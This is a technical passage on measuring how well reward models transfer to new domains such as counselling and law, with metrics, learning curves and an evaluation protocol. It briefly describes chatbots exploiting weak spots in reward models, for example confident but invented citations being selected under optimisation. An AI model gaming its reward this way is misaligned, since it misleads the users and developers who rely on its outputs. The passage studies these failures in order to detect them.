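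Accuracy on the pairs in which the shorter answer won also helps show whether a reward model favors length. Starling-RM-34B matched 62.9% of all the Arena votes but only 39.2% of those in which the shorter answer won. Nemotron-4-340B matched 59.3% and 62.7%, respectively. A developer moving to a field that values brevity might do better with Nemotron, although its overall score is lower. Splitting the votes this way takes almost no extra work, though style control and rewritten pairs can separate length from content more carefully.

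The last baseline is a mixture with the total number of pairs held fixed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two general collections, separately and together, and the combination had the best average score with every base model. Such a gain could come just from having more data, unless the developer cuts the combined set to the size of one of its parts. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on counselling by keeping the total at 10,000 pairs.

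An experiment that keeps the total number of preference pairs fixed shows whether specialist pairs are more useful than the general pairs they replace. Testing whether general data helps a developer who has 500 specialist pairs and can't get more requires a different comparison, between a reward model trained on those 500 pairs alone and one trained on the same 500 plus general data.

### Gains on the target and losses on the source

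Le and colleagues measure transfer against another baseline, the small model that supplied the training labels. Their Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is the student's improvement over that model on the target. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from a different source than the training data:

AOG = student's accuracy on target − small model's accuracy on target.

The Net Transfer Score (NTS) subtracts any accuracy lost on the source:

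NTS = AOG − max(0, small model's accuracy on source − student's accuracy on source).

SEAM, the method that labels pairs using stated principles, shows most clearly why the second measure is needed. With HelpSteer3 as the source and Anthropic Helpful as the target, the small Llama model scored 52.96% on the target and the SEAM student scored 62.91%, so the AOG is 9.95 points. On HelpSteer3, accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.36%, a loss of 15.67 points. The NTS is therefore 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72.

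Whether that deduction is fair depends on how the reward model will be used. The loss on the source matters to a company that wants one model for both kinds of conversation, but a company that will only score the target can ignore it. On the target alone, SEAM beat even the large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, by about two points. The formula's equal weighting of points lost on the source and points gained on the target is also a choice.

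Neither AOG nor NTS measures the remaining shortfall. The small model was barely better than guessing on the target, so it was easy to improve on, but the SEAM student was still 9.7 points below a model trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Outside this setting, AOG and NTS are more useful if the developer replaces the small model as the baseline with whatever they use now, such as a prompted judge. The AOG is then the improvement from switching, and the NTS also accounts for any performance lost elsewhere.

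Ratios need more care than differences because a small denominator can inflate them. Le and colleagues also report the student's gain over the small model as a percentage of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on the original labels. For Qwen on PKU, that gap was only 0.08 points, so the SEAM student's 3.4-point gain came to about 4,200% of it.

### Source data measured in target comparisons

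A developer deciding whether to pay experts needs to know how many expert comparisons the general data can replace. The idea comes from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), which compared language models trained on ordinary text and then Python code with models trained on Python alone. It calculated how much more Python the second group would have needed to predict code as well as the first, and called this amount the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, training on text first helped as much as adding about 1,000 times the Python it had been given.

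When Python was scarce, the amount followed a simple formula,

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of target data, N the number of parameters, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Ten times as much Python therefore raised the value of the text only about 1.5 times, while a model ten times larger raised it about 2.4 times. With plentiful Python, pretraining on text made the smallest models worse, so its value was negative.

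Hernandez and colleagues tested their formula only on text prediction with Python as the target, so it may not hold for preference comparisons. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula and predicts the loss directly from the two amounts of data, rather than converting it into equivalent target data, which gets complicated. But a developer can read the value off a learning curve without any formula. The figures below are invented.

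| Target comparisons | Accuracy, target data only | Accuracy, source data first | Value of the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 68 | about 700 comparisons |
| 500 | 66 | 74 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 75 | about 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 74 | 76 | about 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 77 | 76 | about −800 |

With 500 target comparisons and the source data, the model reaches 74%. Without the source data, it needs 2,000 target comparisons to reach 74%, so the source data is worth 1,500 target comparisons, or $15,000 if each expert comparison costs $10. The other values come from interpolating between rows, treating each doubling of the data as an equal step. With 4,000 target comparisons, the source data makes the model slightly worse, which is called negative transfer.

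The estimate is less precise where the curve is flatter. In this example, 75% corresponds to about 2,500 target comparisons, but a one-point error in either direction would change that to 2,000 or 3,200. If the model with source data scores higher than any point on the target-only curve, the curve gives only a minimum for the equivalent number of target comparisons.

In counselling, such curves would show how much general data would help a developer with 200 specialist comparisons, far fewer than Zhang and colleagues used.

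### From test accuracy to better answers

Developers use reward models to select better answers or train for them, so a reward model's accuracy matters only if it predicts how well this works. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection fairly well. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, mostly for prompts that real users wrote. They tested 113 reward models on it and then had each pick from 16 responses to problems in maths, code, factual knowledge and other areas. The average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. Scores on the maths section predicted results in maths and code especially well, which supports testing in the domain where the model will be used. The correlation is probably lower among the few good candidates a developer would consider, because the 113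 models varied widely in quality.

Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a Tulu 3 chatbot with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average to about 60.

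There were two exceptions, both relevant to borrowed reward models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different branches of the Llama family. They also dropped when the reward model had trained on a different collection of prompts from the one used in PPO. Some of the most accurate reward models then hardly improved the chatbot. Benchmark scores may therefore be least informative for reward models borrowed from another domain, since these will usually have trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the released model.

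Frick and colleagues used human judges to test whether reward models that agree more with human preferences produce better chatbots. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each model's preferences. They put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with earlier Arena votes and how the chatbot trained on its preferences was rated.

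| Reward model | Agreement with earlier votes (%) | Chatbot's Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 1172 |

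Each rating is uncertain by about ten points either way, so visitors did not measurably prefer the chatbots produced by four of the nine reward models to the original. All nine reward models ranked high on RewardBench, but those with higher RewardBench scores tended to have lower ratings.

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings better than any other measure they tried, and they reported a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The correlation for the accuracies in the table is about 0.7, but it falls to about 0.3 without the two Athene models, which weakens this evidence. Most of the training prompts also came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the test votes, so the experiment shows that accuracy can predict results when the prompts match, but it doesn't test a reward model moved to another domain.

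They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot in training will exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. If so, a developer should check the reward model's accuracy on the worst topic within the target domain as well as its overall accuracy.

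### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy measures only whether the better response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a chatbot mostly writes one of three answers, A, B and C, where A is best and C is worst. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. It ranks them correctly, but the scores are close together because most of its range separates these answers from gibberish that the chatbot never writes. Another reward model scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. It wrongly ranks C above B, but it gives the chatbot a much stronger incentive to write A.

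*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the first kind of model can be the worse teacher. The paper measures the variance of the scores over the chatbot's own responses, which is about 0.0003 for the first model in the example and 0.13 for the second. The minimum training time needed to raise true quality by a given amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can even be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong.

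The proofs simplify training by assuming exact gradients, and some apply only to a model with a separate parameter for every possible output. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters matched the theory. In some of them, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward. Accuracy still matters, because a reward model that strongly favors worse outputs trains the language model to produce them.

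The variance of the scores depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can clearly separate one chatbot's responses and give nearly equal scores to another's. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance without adding information, so comparisons between reward models need a common scale. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling doesn't affect it, which may be partly why accuracy predicts it better.

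### Optimisation changes the test

Choosing responses for high scores, or training a chatbot to produce them, also changes which responses the reward model evaluates. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's responses contain some trick that the reward model overrates, such as confident but invented citations. A random pair includes at least one such response about 4% of the time, so these responses hardly affect pairwise accuracy. A batch of 32 includes at least one about 48% of the time, and the reward model will tend to give it the highest score.

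In programming tasks, Frick and colleagues found that with many of the reward models, the selected program got better as the number of candidates rose, then worse. Reinforcement learning can shift responses further than selection does, because the chatbot learns to write more of whatever scores well. Held-out pairs predate that change. Razin and colleagues point out that the reward model needs to be accurate on the training prompts and the chatbot's current responses, and that a benchmark can misestimate this accuracy. The change in responses is a second distribution shift on top of the move to a new domain, so a reward model that passes a test in the new domain can still fail as the chatbot's responses change.

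### When the prompt states the preference

Most benchmarks apply one standard of quality to all users. *RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether a reward model changes its choice when the user wants something different. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and four prompts, each suited to one of the responses. In one task, one person needs a precise definition of armed robbery for court documents, and another has to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop. The terse, formal response suits only the first person.

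The best of 24 set-ups picked the right response 49.27% of the time, about a third of the way from chance (25%) to a perfect score. A model that ignores the prompt would also score 25%, because it would choose the same response for all four prompts and be right once. A fixed preference for long or formal answers therefore can't raise the score, so this test is less affected by such biases than most.

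Skywork V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 49.16% and was much steadier than a prompted judge with 235 billion. When the same request was reworded twice, Skywork ranked all four responses in the same order 58% of the time, and the judge only 16%. Skywork's pairwise accuracy was 70%, so if its errors were independent, it would pick the best of four responses only 34% of the time.

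A model can score below chance because of how a benchmark counts ties. Llama-3.1-8B picked the right response 9.6% of the time when asked to rate each one from 1 to 10, probably because equal ratings counted as errors.

*RMGAP* tests how well a reward model handles a criterion shift, but only in cases where the prompt indicates the new standard. It covers style but not expertise. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, so some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful labels.

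### Distances between reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC in 2020, a distance that compares two reward functions directly, without a test set of preferences. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes EPIC as treating two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same best behaviour, even if their numbers differ. The paper reports using it successfully for a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient.

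EPIC is a poor fit for language because it needs a record of each state, the action taken and the state that followed, whereas a finished answer normally gets one score for the whole text. Ellis and colleagues also learned simulated preferences about writing on a veterinary forum and tested them on a philosophy forum. The comments lack the detail EPIC needs, so the researchers left it out of that experiment and compared how two reward functions would choose among the philosophy comments. The simulated preferences were weighted sums of features such as readability and sentiment, so the experiment provides little evidence about what philosophers value.

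Measuring the distance between two reward functions requires having both, and nobody has the true reward function for law or counselling. A developer can still compare a reward model trained on the source domain with one trained on the target domain, using unlabelled responses. The pairs they rank differently are the ones most worth having an expert label, though the two models may also agree and both be wrong.

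### A protocol

A developer with a general reward model and access to a few experts could proceed as follows.

1. **Build the test from the target domain.** Collect about 500 pairs of responses from the chatbot that will be used, and have at least two experts judge each pair independently. Keep all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test. At 70% accuracy, 500 independent pairs give a margin of error of about four points either way.
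2. **Run the cheap baselines.** Score the general reward model, its prompted base model, and the rules that pick the longer and the shorter answer. If the prompted model wins, use it as the baseline for everything that follows.
3. **Draw two learning curves.** Train the same base model on, say, 250, 500 and 1,000 target comparisons, with and without the source data, and repeat each run three times. Add one mixture whose total equals the largest target set. Read off how many target comparisons the source data is worth.
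4. **Compare models pair by pair.** Count the test pairs on which only one of two models is right. If the split is 60 to 40, the difference is four points on 500 pairs and only just distinguishable from chance. Report the pairs in which the shorter answer won, and the weakest topic, separately.
5. **Test the intended use.** Have each candidate pick from 16 new responses per prompt, and ask experts to compare its picks with random ones without knowing which is which. Huang and colleagues ran a smaller check of this kind in law, with four answers per question.
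6. **Before reinforcement learning, check the spread of scores** on the chatbot's own responses. Then train in short stages and have experts judge new responses after each one. Stop if the scores keep rising and the experts' verdicts don't.
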